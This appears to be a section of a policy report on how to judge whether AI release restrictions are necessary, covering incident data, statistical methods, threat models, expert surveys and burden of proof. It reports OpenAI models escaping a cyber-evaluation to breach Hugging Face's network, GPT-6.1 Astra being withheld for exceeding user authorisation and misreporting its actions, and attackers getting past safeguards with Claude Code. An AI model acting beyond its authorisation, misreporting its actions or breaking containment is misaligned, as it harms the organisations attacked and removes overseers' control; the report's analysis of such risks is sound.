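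Judging whether safeguards are enough requires measuring what a model can do without them, and in this incident the measurement itself caused harm. OpenAI had been warned. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network, but the responders on duty advised that the test could continue. The harm therefore came from testing under poor containment and isn't a reason to skip such tests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports the view that three US state laws on frontier AI would seemingly not have required OpenAI to report the incident. If so, a similar event elsewhere could stay secret and be missing from any count of public incidents.

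*Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

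Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security. Laboratory tests had already suggested this harm, since OpenAI's Astra completes very few exploit-building tasks for defenders under standard safeguards. But one refusal can't show how often models refuse defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that estimating this, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed, would take matched trials of incident response.

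A milder fix would have been to verify companies like Hugging Face in advance, which might have let a hosted model do the work without loosening safeguards for the public. OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which they can do only if someone publishes the weights.

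### Building the missing comparison

When a policy was not assigned at random, economists and epidemiologists often estimate its effect with quasi-experimental methods, which use data from other times or places to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Researchers could apply three of these methods to release restrictions, but each needs data that hardly exist.

An interrupted time series compares the trend in an outcome before a change with the trend afterwards. Let Y_t be the number of attacks in week t, and let D_t be 0 before the restriction and 1 once it begins in week t₀. The usual model is

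Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t − t₀)D_t + error

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the trend. Researchers need many weeks of consistent counts before and after the change in access to estimate these values, and nothing else that affects attacks can change at the same time.

Mythos Preview can't support a before-and-after comparison because Anthropic never let the public use it before restricting it. The restriction therefore changed nothing for attackers, and the series has no break. The series for Fable 5 does have a break, but the model had been available for only three days before the order.

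Even good counts vary by chance, which can hide a restriction's effect. Garrity reports that attackers began exploiting about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in similar periods of the two previous years. If such counts vary at random around 195, the 2026 count would have to differ from the average of the earlier two by about 33 to be statistically significant. A restriction that prevented a tenth of these attacks would lower the count by only about 20, which is too little to detect.

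Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. The researcher measures the change in a group that the policy affected and subtracts the change in a similar group that it didn't. The method relies on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Suppose someone counts attacks on software that Glasswing's partners scanned and on similar software that nobody scanned. These numbers are invented:

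| | Before April | After April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned software | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Unscanned software | 40 | 52 | +12 |

The estimate is 4 − 12 = −8, which suggests that Glasswing prevented eight attacks. But the same figures could arise if it prevented none. Each group might have suffered 48 attacks without the project, and four attackers who found the scanned software harder to break into might have chosen the other kind instead. The total would then be 96 with or without Glasswing. The method can also understate the benefit, because a fix to an open-source library that both groups use protects both.

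Anthropic's choice of the most important software could also bias the results, because attackers may already have been focusing on it more each month. Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only what early access did for defenders, not the effect of keeping everyone else out.

The June order could have allowed a better comparison. As written, it applied to foreign nationals, so researchers might have compared their activity with that of US users, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Trusted organisations regained Mythos 5 a few days before other users regained Fable, but that is too short a time to see a change in anyone's security.

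Synthetic control is for cases where no single comparison is close enough. The researcher takes several unaffected units and finds the weighted average that best matches the affected one before the policy. In a classic application, economists estimated the effect of California's 1988 tobacco programme by comparing cigarette sales there with a weighted mix of other states. If unit 1 is the affected one and w_j is the weight on unit j, the estimated effect at time t is

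Y_1t − Σ w_j Y_jt

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For release decisions, the affected unit might be a country whose government restricts a model, and the others might be countries that still allow it. Researchers would need a long record of attacks in each country, collected in the same way. But attacks cross borders, so a restriction in one country could reduce harm in all of them or in none.

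The method also needs many comparison units. To check whether an effect could be due to chance, researchers usually pretend that each unaffected unit had received the policy and see how often the apparent effect is as large as the one in the affected unit. With J comparison units, the smallest possible P value is 1/(J + 1), which is about 17% for five comparison countries and 5% for 19.

### Why AI releases are hard to study this way

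Substitution undermines all three methods. Someone who loses Fable can turn to another model, and a rival's release can change the whole market in a week, so the comparison group is always exposed to what is being studied. A weak measured effect might mean that the model was harmless or that attackers switched to something equally dangerous, and these have different implications for a rule that binds every developer.

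People also react to a restriction before it ends. Anthropic announced in April that models like Mythos were coming, and software companies responded right away. Brinqa, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, describes very large monthly patch releases from April on and says vendors are using AI themselves to find flaws. If attacks fall in the autumn, the cause could be Glasswing, vendors' own AI tools, or fear caused by the announcement. Attackers can also prepare, perhaps by saving flaws for later.

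Harm may also occur long after the access that made it possible. Among vulnerabilities added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, the median gap between publication and exploitation was 80 days. An attacker who found a flaw with Fable on 10 June might not use it until September, which a simple study would count as a period of normal access.

Counts of AI-assisted attacks are unreliable because victims often don't report attacks and may not know whether the attacker used AI. Hugging Face examined its own intrusion closely and still couldn't tell which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward. Developers have better information in their usage logs but seldom publish it in a form outsiders could compare.

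### Nineteen quiet days

Very serious incidents are rare, so even with better records, seeing none during a short withdrawal would be weak evidence that the withdrawal worked. Suppose that, with Fable available, serious AI-enabled incidents would happen once a year on average and independently of one another. The expected number in 19 days would be 19/365, or about 0.05. Even if a 19-day withdrawal had no effect, the chance of seeing no incidents would be e^(−0.05), or about 95%.

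If the withdrawal prevents every incident, the chance of seeing none is 100%. Someone who gave even odds to these two possibilities should therefore raise the probability that the withdrawal prevents every incident from 50% to about 51% after 19 days without one. The absence of a disaster between 12 June and 1 July is almost no evidence about whether the order was needed. The absence of a disaster in the first few weeks after Fable came back was just as likely to be luck, though a continued absence becomes better evidence as the months pass.

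It helps to ask how long a study would have to run. Let r be the share of incidents that still happen under the restriction, so that r = 0.5 means it prevents half. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the period without the restriction has to be long enough to expect about

n = 3.1/(1 − √r)²

incidents, and the period with it has to be equally long. For r = 0.5, n is 36. For r = 0.9, it is about 1,170.

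| Incidents a year without the restriction | Length of each period to detect a 50% cut | Length of each period to detect a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 years | About 1,170 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 12 years |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | 6 weeks |

No real release will ever supply enough data on the catastrophes that worry governments most, but 19 days could be plenty for everyday misuse if the restriction has a large effect and somebody records the attacks. VulnCheck already runs vulnerable machines as bait for attackers, and providers could count attempts to get harmful help from the models that stay available. A sudden rise in such attempts on GPT-5.5 after 12 June would have been good evidence that would-be attackers were switching to it.

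The drawback is that common incidents may have different causes from rare ones. Opportunists carry out many small attacks but may be unable to carry out a large one, so a restriction might stop thousands of frauds but not an attack on a power grid, or the reverse.

Developers could also create better comparisons as they widen access. Anthropic later admitted 150 more organisations to Glasswing. If it had chosen 75 of them at random to join first, the difference in patching between the two groups over the next few months would have shown how much access to the model helps defenders, without assuming parallel trends.

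## Threat models, incident reports and expert judgement

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic with an AI model's help, and trying to cause one as an experiment is not permissible, so analysts estimate the risk from accounts of how an attack would work, records of smaller attacks, and expert judgement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a confident assessment requires both a sound threat model (an account of how someone would use an AI model to cause the harm) and a robust way to test it. It judged the research on AI and biological risk at the time to be young and often speculative.

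### Multiplying the steps of an attack

A threat model breaks an attack into steps that must all succeed. If p_k is the chance of completing step k, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, the chance of completing all n steps is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

The table applies this to an invented extortion attack.

| Situation | Get in | Take control | Spread | Get paid | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
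| No AI | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 3.6% |
| AI makes getting in certain | 100% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4.0% |
| AI helps with taking control | 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 7.2% |
| The same, but victims keep better backups | 90% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 3.6% |

In the second and third rows, AI adds ten percentage points to the success rate of one step. Raising that rate from 90% to 100% increases overall success by only 11%, while raising it from 10% to 20% doubles overall success. Uplift therefore matters most at bottlenecks, and a model that excels at something attackers already do well adds little risk.

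In the last row, better backups reduce the risk exactly as much as withholding the model would, which bears on whether withholding it is necessary. Halving any step halves the product, so a defence at a step that AI doesn't affect can cancel the uplift.

Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose half of all attackers can complete every step and the other half can complete none. Each of ten steps then has a 50% success rate across all attackers, and multiplying those rates gives 0.1%, but the true chance of success is 50%. An attacker who can retry a 10% step ten times gets through it 65% of the time if the attempts are independent. Small gains also compound, so raising the success rate of each of ten steps by a tenth makes the whole attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

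All these numbers depend on who is attacking. Zhang found that developers often don't state this, and proposed that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If developers don't specify these, they could cite the threat from a state agency to justify a restriction that only stops hobbyists.

### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

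Several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). These results don't show how large the risk is. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate it for one scenario, in which a person or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic.

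The model has six parameters: how many people there are of a given type, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would get past practical obstacles such as the police, what share would try in a given year, how likely a released virus is to cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti set the values using past cases, comparable events, interviews and a forecasting survey. The AI scenario assumes that AI models raise the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and that they also help plan an attack. The brackets give 90% intervals.

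| | Baseline | AI scenario, no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, mainly because the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists. The upper end of the interval for the chance of an epidemic is 85 times the lower end. Intervals this wide are normal when analysts multiply uncertain factors. If six independent factors could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be about 15 times too high or too low.

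Much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever want to do this, is common to both columns, so the overlap between the two intervals doesn't make the increase itself doubtful. The uncertainty does make it hard to compare the risk with a tolerance. If society would accept a 0.5% chance per year, the central estimate for the AI scenario is twice that limit, but values well below the limit are also plausible.

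Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) reviewed the model. Their median estimates were close to Righetti's, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. But they had read a draft of the reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

The scenario also assumes a ten-point gain, and the wet-lab trial of mid-2025 found no gain on its main outcome. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards, comparing them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars, and doesn't conclude that developers should withhold models that reach the threshold. If the numbers are right, they support the claim that release without safeguards would cause serious harm, but they don't show that withholding models is the only way to prevent it.

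### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Cybercrime happens constantly, so a model of it can start from real data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated the chance of success from the steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

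Nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. One scenario, ransomware against small firms, required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different specialists.

The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts had narrowed the ranges they were given. On ransomware, where human and simulated experts can be compared, the humans estimated a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans' average was also above the middle half of their distribution, so a small chance of very large harm accounted for much of that average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact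 numbers.

The models are less useful for release decisions because they leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is the main difference between a safeguarded release and an unrestricted one. If that chance were 5% and everything else stayed the same, safeguards would remove 95% of the added harm, and a claim that they were too weak would have to be based on the remaining 5%.

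### What misuse reports document

Since 2025, AI developers have reported real attacks carried out with their models. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the second case, though Claude sometimes invented login details.

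These cases are good evidence that serious attackers use frontier models and can get past safeguards, but poor evidence that the attackers needed those models. The espionage group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and state agencies broke into networks long before they had AI. A Ukrainian government report from July 2025 described malware that used an open-weight Qwen model instead of a closed one to write its commands, which no access limit on a closed model would have prevented.

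The missing quantity is again the probability of necessity, this time for the attack instead of the restriction. It is the probability that a successful AI-assisted attack would have failed without the model. Suppose that comparable groups succeed against 20% of targets without a frontier model and 25% with one. If using the model never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, then a fifth of the successful AI-assisted attacks needed the model. Misuse reports don't give either percentage, because they describe attacks that someone noticed and leave out failed attempts and groups that succeeded without AI.

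The same reports contain some evidence about a milder measure, which is to monitor use and ban accounts that misuse the model. Anthropic found both campaigns through its own monitoring and banned the accounts, which it could not have done with an open-weight model. But it acted after some victims had been harmed, and nobody outside the company knows how many campaigns it missed.

Reports of detected misuse also distort the picture of who the attackers are. Suppose that 100 clumsy attackers and 20 skilled ones misuse a model, and the provider catches 80% of the clumsy attackers and 5% of the skilled ones. Its report will cover 80 clumsy attackers and one skilled one. Skilled attackers make up 17% of all attackers but about 1% of the reported cases, so a reader would probably overestimate how much an account check could achieve. Attackers publicise mainly their successes, as Murray and colleagues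 note. Victims can report only what they detect, and may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds that misuse incidents were still rising rapidly up to August 2026, based on records that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles from media reports. Without a denominator, such as the number of users or attempted attacks, this rise can't show that models have become more dangerous. If incidents double while users triple, misuse per user falls by a third. Growing press interest can also raise the count by itself.

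### How experts' guesses become a number

Researchers usually gather estimates in rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their reasons and then estimate again. A computer draws thousands of random values from the resulting ranges and multiplies them to get a distribution for the total.

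Discussion helps catch misunderstandings. One ransomware expert had given a value for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. But discussion can also bring experts into agreement without making their estimates more accurate.

The choice between mean and median matters a great deal for rare events. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, over seven times as high, almost entirely because of the 10% estimate.

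The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Their mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 was 21% (95% interval 15.1 to 27.5%) if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The interval reflects how much the mean might vary with a different sample of experts, not the range in which the true risk probably lies.

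"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert thinking of several years of cybercrime could reasonably give a far higher estimate than one thinking of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030 for a much worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. These figures can't be compared directly, so choosing one to inform a release decision requires first deciding which harm the restriction is supposed to prevent.

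### The forecasting record

AI models' benchmark scores have recently risen faster than most forecasters expected in their near-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most respondents therefore underestimated what the models could do on a test, but this does not show that forecasts of harm are also too low.

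Forecasters made the opposite mistake when predicting how much the models would help people. In the wet-lab trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, far fewer than the 77 forecasters had expected. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, predicted 40%, and superforecasters predicted 16%, although the groups were so small that their ranking could be partly due to chance.

Learning the result had little effect on their views of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This may be reasonable, since the risk also depends on how many people would try to cause an outbreak, what they could obtain and how well governments would respond. But for the same reason, correctly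 predicting benchmark scores does not show that someone can predict harm.

Harm forecasts are also almost impossible to check. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, but no nuclear attack or mass-casualty biological attack followed, so whether the forecast event happened depends on what counts as an attack. Even with a clear outcome, one event can't show whether 50% was a good estimate. Forecasts of rarer events are harder still to check. Whether the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%, decades will usually pass without one. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

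Forecasts about policies are even harder to check, because no one can observe what would have happened under the option not taken. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, lists calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. Forecasters could at least build a track record on smaller questions whose answers can be checked, such as how long a new safeguard will withstand expert attack.

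### Encryption exports and bird flu

The results of some past restrictions are partly known. For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies often sold foreigners versions with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a researcher in France broke one in eight days. By 1999, a survey had found 805 foreign encryption products in 35 countries, and the government lifted most of the controls the next year. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weakened versions.

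The history of export controls on encryption supports two warnings about AI. Substitutes can make a restriction pointless, and a deliberately weakened product can hurt the people who depend on it. That history doesn't show that controls on AI must fail in the same way. A small team could write encryption software from published mathematics, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Encryption also mainly protects its users. In addition, a provider can monitor how people use a hosted model, which was never possible with exported software.

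Limits on pathogen research seem a closer parallel to the biological case. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets to leave key details out of their papers. The details were meant to go only to scientists who needed them, but there was no workable system for this. In March 2012 the board reconsidered, and both teams published in full that year.

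The episode shows that a milder measure has to be feasible to count as an alternative. Vetted access was a good idea in 2012, but there was no system to provide it, whereas AI developers now run identity checks and can cut off a user. The lack of a known attack based on the papers proves little, for the same reason that the months without reported misuse of GPT-2 did. The board dealt with a few laboratories that depend on public money, special facilities and physical samples, so its experience is a poor guide to software that spreads by copying.

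### Estimates that include a weaker measure

Very few of these studies estimate what a milder measure would achieve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does so for cyberattacks. It estimates the harm a model adds when anyone can use it through an API, then multiplies that by an "exposure scalar" for each other form of release. The scalar is 1 for a public API, lower for vetted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

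For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, they calculate that a restriction would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm under $1 billion a year. The figure depends on their starting estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If added harm rises in proportion to that cost, the required level ranges from 7.5% at the low end of the interval to 0.75% at the high end. The $1 billion limit also comes from a Californian law about single incidents, but the calculation applies it to a full year of harm.

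More importantly, nobody has measured the scalars. Anterola and colleagues set them by judgement and say their evidence is weakest on what release conditions achieve. Whether vetted access reduces exposure to 1.5% depends on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks work and how many accounts are stolen. Their model is useful because it identifies the number a developer would have to prove, but it can't show that vetted access is enough or that only internal use would be enough.

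The survey by Williams and colleagues also included weaker measures. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell back to 0.4% with closed weights, protection against jailbreaks, and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers. Those measures would be enough if the tolerable risk were 0.5%, making it unnecessary to keep the public off a hosted model, but they would fall just short if it were 0.35%. The estimate is based on experts' guesses, and because it bundles closed weights with jailbreak protection, it can't show whether open weights plus screening would have done nearly as well.

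Threat models and expert estimates are therefore most useful for the claim that release would cause intolerable harm, and misuse reports can confirm that some of the assumed attackers exist. They provide much less evidence that no weaker measure would work, partly because the people who produce them usually want to learn whether a model is dangerous. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" measures undefined to avoid steering their experts, and did not ask which ones would work. Providers also hold most of the data on safeguards. With little extra effort, researchers could ask experts to estimate each step of an attack with the model withheld, with vetted access, with public access behind safeguards, and with open weights. The answers would still be guesses, but they would cover the options the developer has to choose between.

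## How much evidence is enough and who should supply it

Much of the evidence on release restrictions is too thin to show whether a milder measure would have been enough. Developers and governments still have to decide what to do when nobody can prove the case either way. Some people would leave a model open until there is good evidence of serious danger. Others would hold it back, because that evidence may arrive only after the harm.

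### Evidence before restriction

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This standard is close to the strict definition of necessity and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. The essay would also require a minimum level of confidence, so that a frightening estimate based on guesswork can't justify a ban. Its main concern is that everyone will otherwise depend on a few companies for a technology they can't inspect, adapt or run themselves.

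In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that research couldn't yet establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. They called for better studies but didn't declare the models safe.

The US government took a similar position that July. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify limits on open weights at the time or to rule out future limits. It advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report in January 2025 (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

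US policy has since been inconsistent. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models but published no estimate of the harm. The same month, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #172* (2026) reported that the government had told CAISI, its own testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations. In September, Trump called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

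### Why proof can come too late

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof will systematically miss some risks because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the same calculation as for blocked jailbreaks, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

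They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a choice between acting early, which may entrench ineffective policies, and acting late, which may leave society exposed.

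Recent events partly support them. The AI Frontiers essay stated in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Eight months later, Mythos Preview could often turn browser flaws into working exploits, which an earlier Claude model had almost never done. Tests of the earlier model would have given little warning of this ability, and a developer who had published Mythos's weights could not have taken them back.

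But supporters of openness have a good answer to the tobacco comparison. Cigarette makers hid the danger of their product, while leading AI developers publicise the danger of theirs, and limits on open weights would handicap their competitors. Demands for more evidence can also delay releases indefinitely, just as they can delay rules. And restrictions do harm that is hard to measure, such as when a software maintainer misses flaws for lack of access to a model.

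The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, such as access limits. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory third-party evaluation before release and a documented release decision. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026), similarly recommend steps that would have few downsides if the risks proved exaggerated.

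So both sides would accept rules that require developers to produce evidence, but they still disagree about whether the public should have access to the model in the meantime.

### A rule that doesn't require certainty

One way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of a restriction with its cost. Restrict when

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm if nothing is done to prevent it, L is the size of the harm, and e is the share of the harm that the restriction averts beyond what the next weaker measure would. C is the extra cost of the restriction over that weaker measure, including what defenders and other legitimate users lose.

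Suppose that the harm would be $1 trillion, the restriction averts an extra 20% of it, and restricting costs $2 billion. The threshold is

p > C/(e × L) = $2 billion / (0.2 × $1 trillion) = 1%

A 1% chance of the harm is therefore enough to justify this restriction, but the threshold is very sensitive to the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A rival's model reduces e to 0.02 | 10% |
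| The harm is $100 billion | 10% |
| The harm is $10 billion | 100%, so the restriction never pays |
| A shorter delay averts as much for $200 million | 0.1% |

If p is uncertain, the rule uses its average. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, the average is 1.55%, so the rule favours restricting the model even though there is only a 50% chance that p is above the threshold. Someone who required strong evidence that p is above the threshold before restricting the model would release it.

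A serious weakness of the rule is that a large enough L can justify almost anything. If the harm is $100 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and no forecaster can reliably distinguish a 0.005% risk from a 0.05% one. This weakness is the best reason for the confidence requirement in the AI Frontiers essay. A partial remedy is to insist on good evidence for e, even when p has to be a guess. Testers can measure whether a safeguard stops an attack or whether a substitute can do the same task, and a restriction with an e near zero does little good however large the catastrophe.

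### Worthwhile restrictions and necessary ones

In the notation of the formal definition, p × e × L equals H(r′) − H(r), the expected harm under the weaker measure minus the expected harm under the restriction. The rule compares this difference with a cost, but a restriction is necessary if the tolerance h* lies between the two levels of harm, regardless of cost.

Suppose p is 2%, so expected harm with no protection is $20 billion. The next weaker measure reduces it to $8 billion and the restriction to $4 billion, a difference of $4 billion.

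| Tolerated harm h* | Restricting costs $2 billion | Restricting costs $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Worthwhile but unnecessary | Neither |
| $5 billion | Worthwhile and necessary | Necessary but not worthwhile |
| $3 billion | Worthwhile but too weak to meet the limit | Neither, and too weak |

A developer who has shown that a restriction satisfies the rule has therefore not shown that the restriction is necessary. The rule does add the proportionality step missing from the definition.

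### Irreversible releases and the value of waiting

The simple rule treats the decision as final, but a developer can often wait, learn more and decide again. This matters most for open weights. Suppose e, L and C are the same as in the first example, but p has a 75% chance of being 0.1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. The average p is 0.825%, just below the threshold, so under the rule the developer should publish.

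Suppose a three-month test costing $100 million would reveal which value of p is right. The developer would then publish the weights if p is low and keep them closed if it is high. The table adds the cost of restricting to the harm that a restriction would have prevented.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $1.65 billion |
| Keep them closed for good | $2 billion |
| Test for three months, then decide | $0.75 billion |

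Waiting is the best choice even though following the rule would mean publishing, and waiting would still be best if the test cost as much as $1 billion.

A developer that hosts its model can release it now and withdraw it if the danger turns out to be high. The expected cost of doing so is about $0.73 billion, slightly less than that of waiting, assuming that any harm would be spread evenly over five years and would stop when access does, and that use reveals as much about the danger as the test would. The argument for delay is therefore much weaker for hosted models, unless a single early incident could be catastrophic or attackers can save what they find for later.

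The benefit of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If it learns nothing, the delay costs $100 million and leaves it with the same choice as before, and a few weeks without an incident provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. A developer who wants more time should be able to name the test it will run and the result that would change its mind. Irreversibility doesn't always favour caution, because restrictions can also have permanent effects, such as a market in which a few companies have become too entrenched to challenge.

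### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier test, the extra harm under a weaker measure was somewhere between 0.2 and 1.1, so it could have been above or below the margin of 0.5. The restriction would therefore stay if the developer had to prove that the weaker measure was enough, but would be lifted if a regulator had to prove that it wasn't.

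OpenAI now makes its own staff responsible for supplying this evidence. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a process based partly on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

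In September, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model fell short at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them what it had done. The concern was more about the model's own behaviour than about misuse by customers.

A failed safety case shows that the developer couldn't demonstrate safety, but it doesn't show that every milder measure would fail. In the explanation, Jain doesn't say whether OpenAI considered, for example, releasing GPT-6.1 Astra without the ability to act on outside systems. Under a process like this, a restriction can be reasonable even if no one has shown that it is necessary.

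The company also decides which dangers to look for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" resembles marginal risk, and "irremediable" covers irreversible harm. But requiring risks to be measurable may exclude the dangers that Casper and colleagues say researchers neglect, although the framework has a separate list of less understood risks for further study.

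Developers are also judging their own work. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said that government-approved regulators should verify such judgements. OpenAI itself supports mandatory national safety rules and a California bill on independent assessments. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company has also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

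When a government orders a developer to withdraw a model, there are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the government. It is overriding the developer's judgement, users can't opt out, and it may be relying on intelligence that nobody else has seen. But the developer holds the test results and usage logs. If officials had to prove danger without them, a developer would gain by not looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court.

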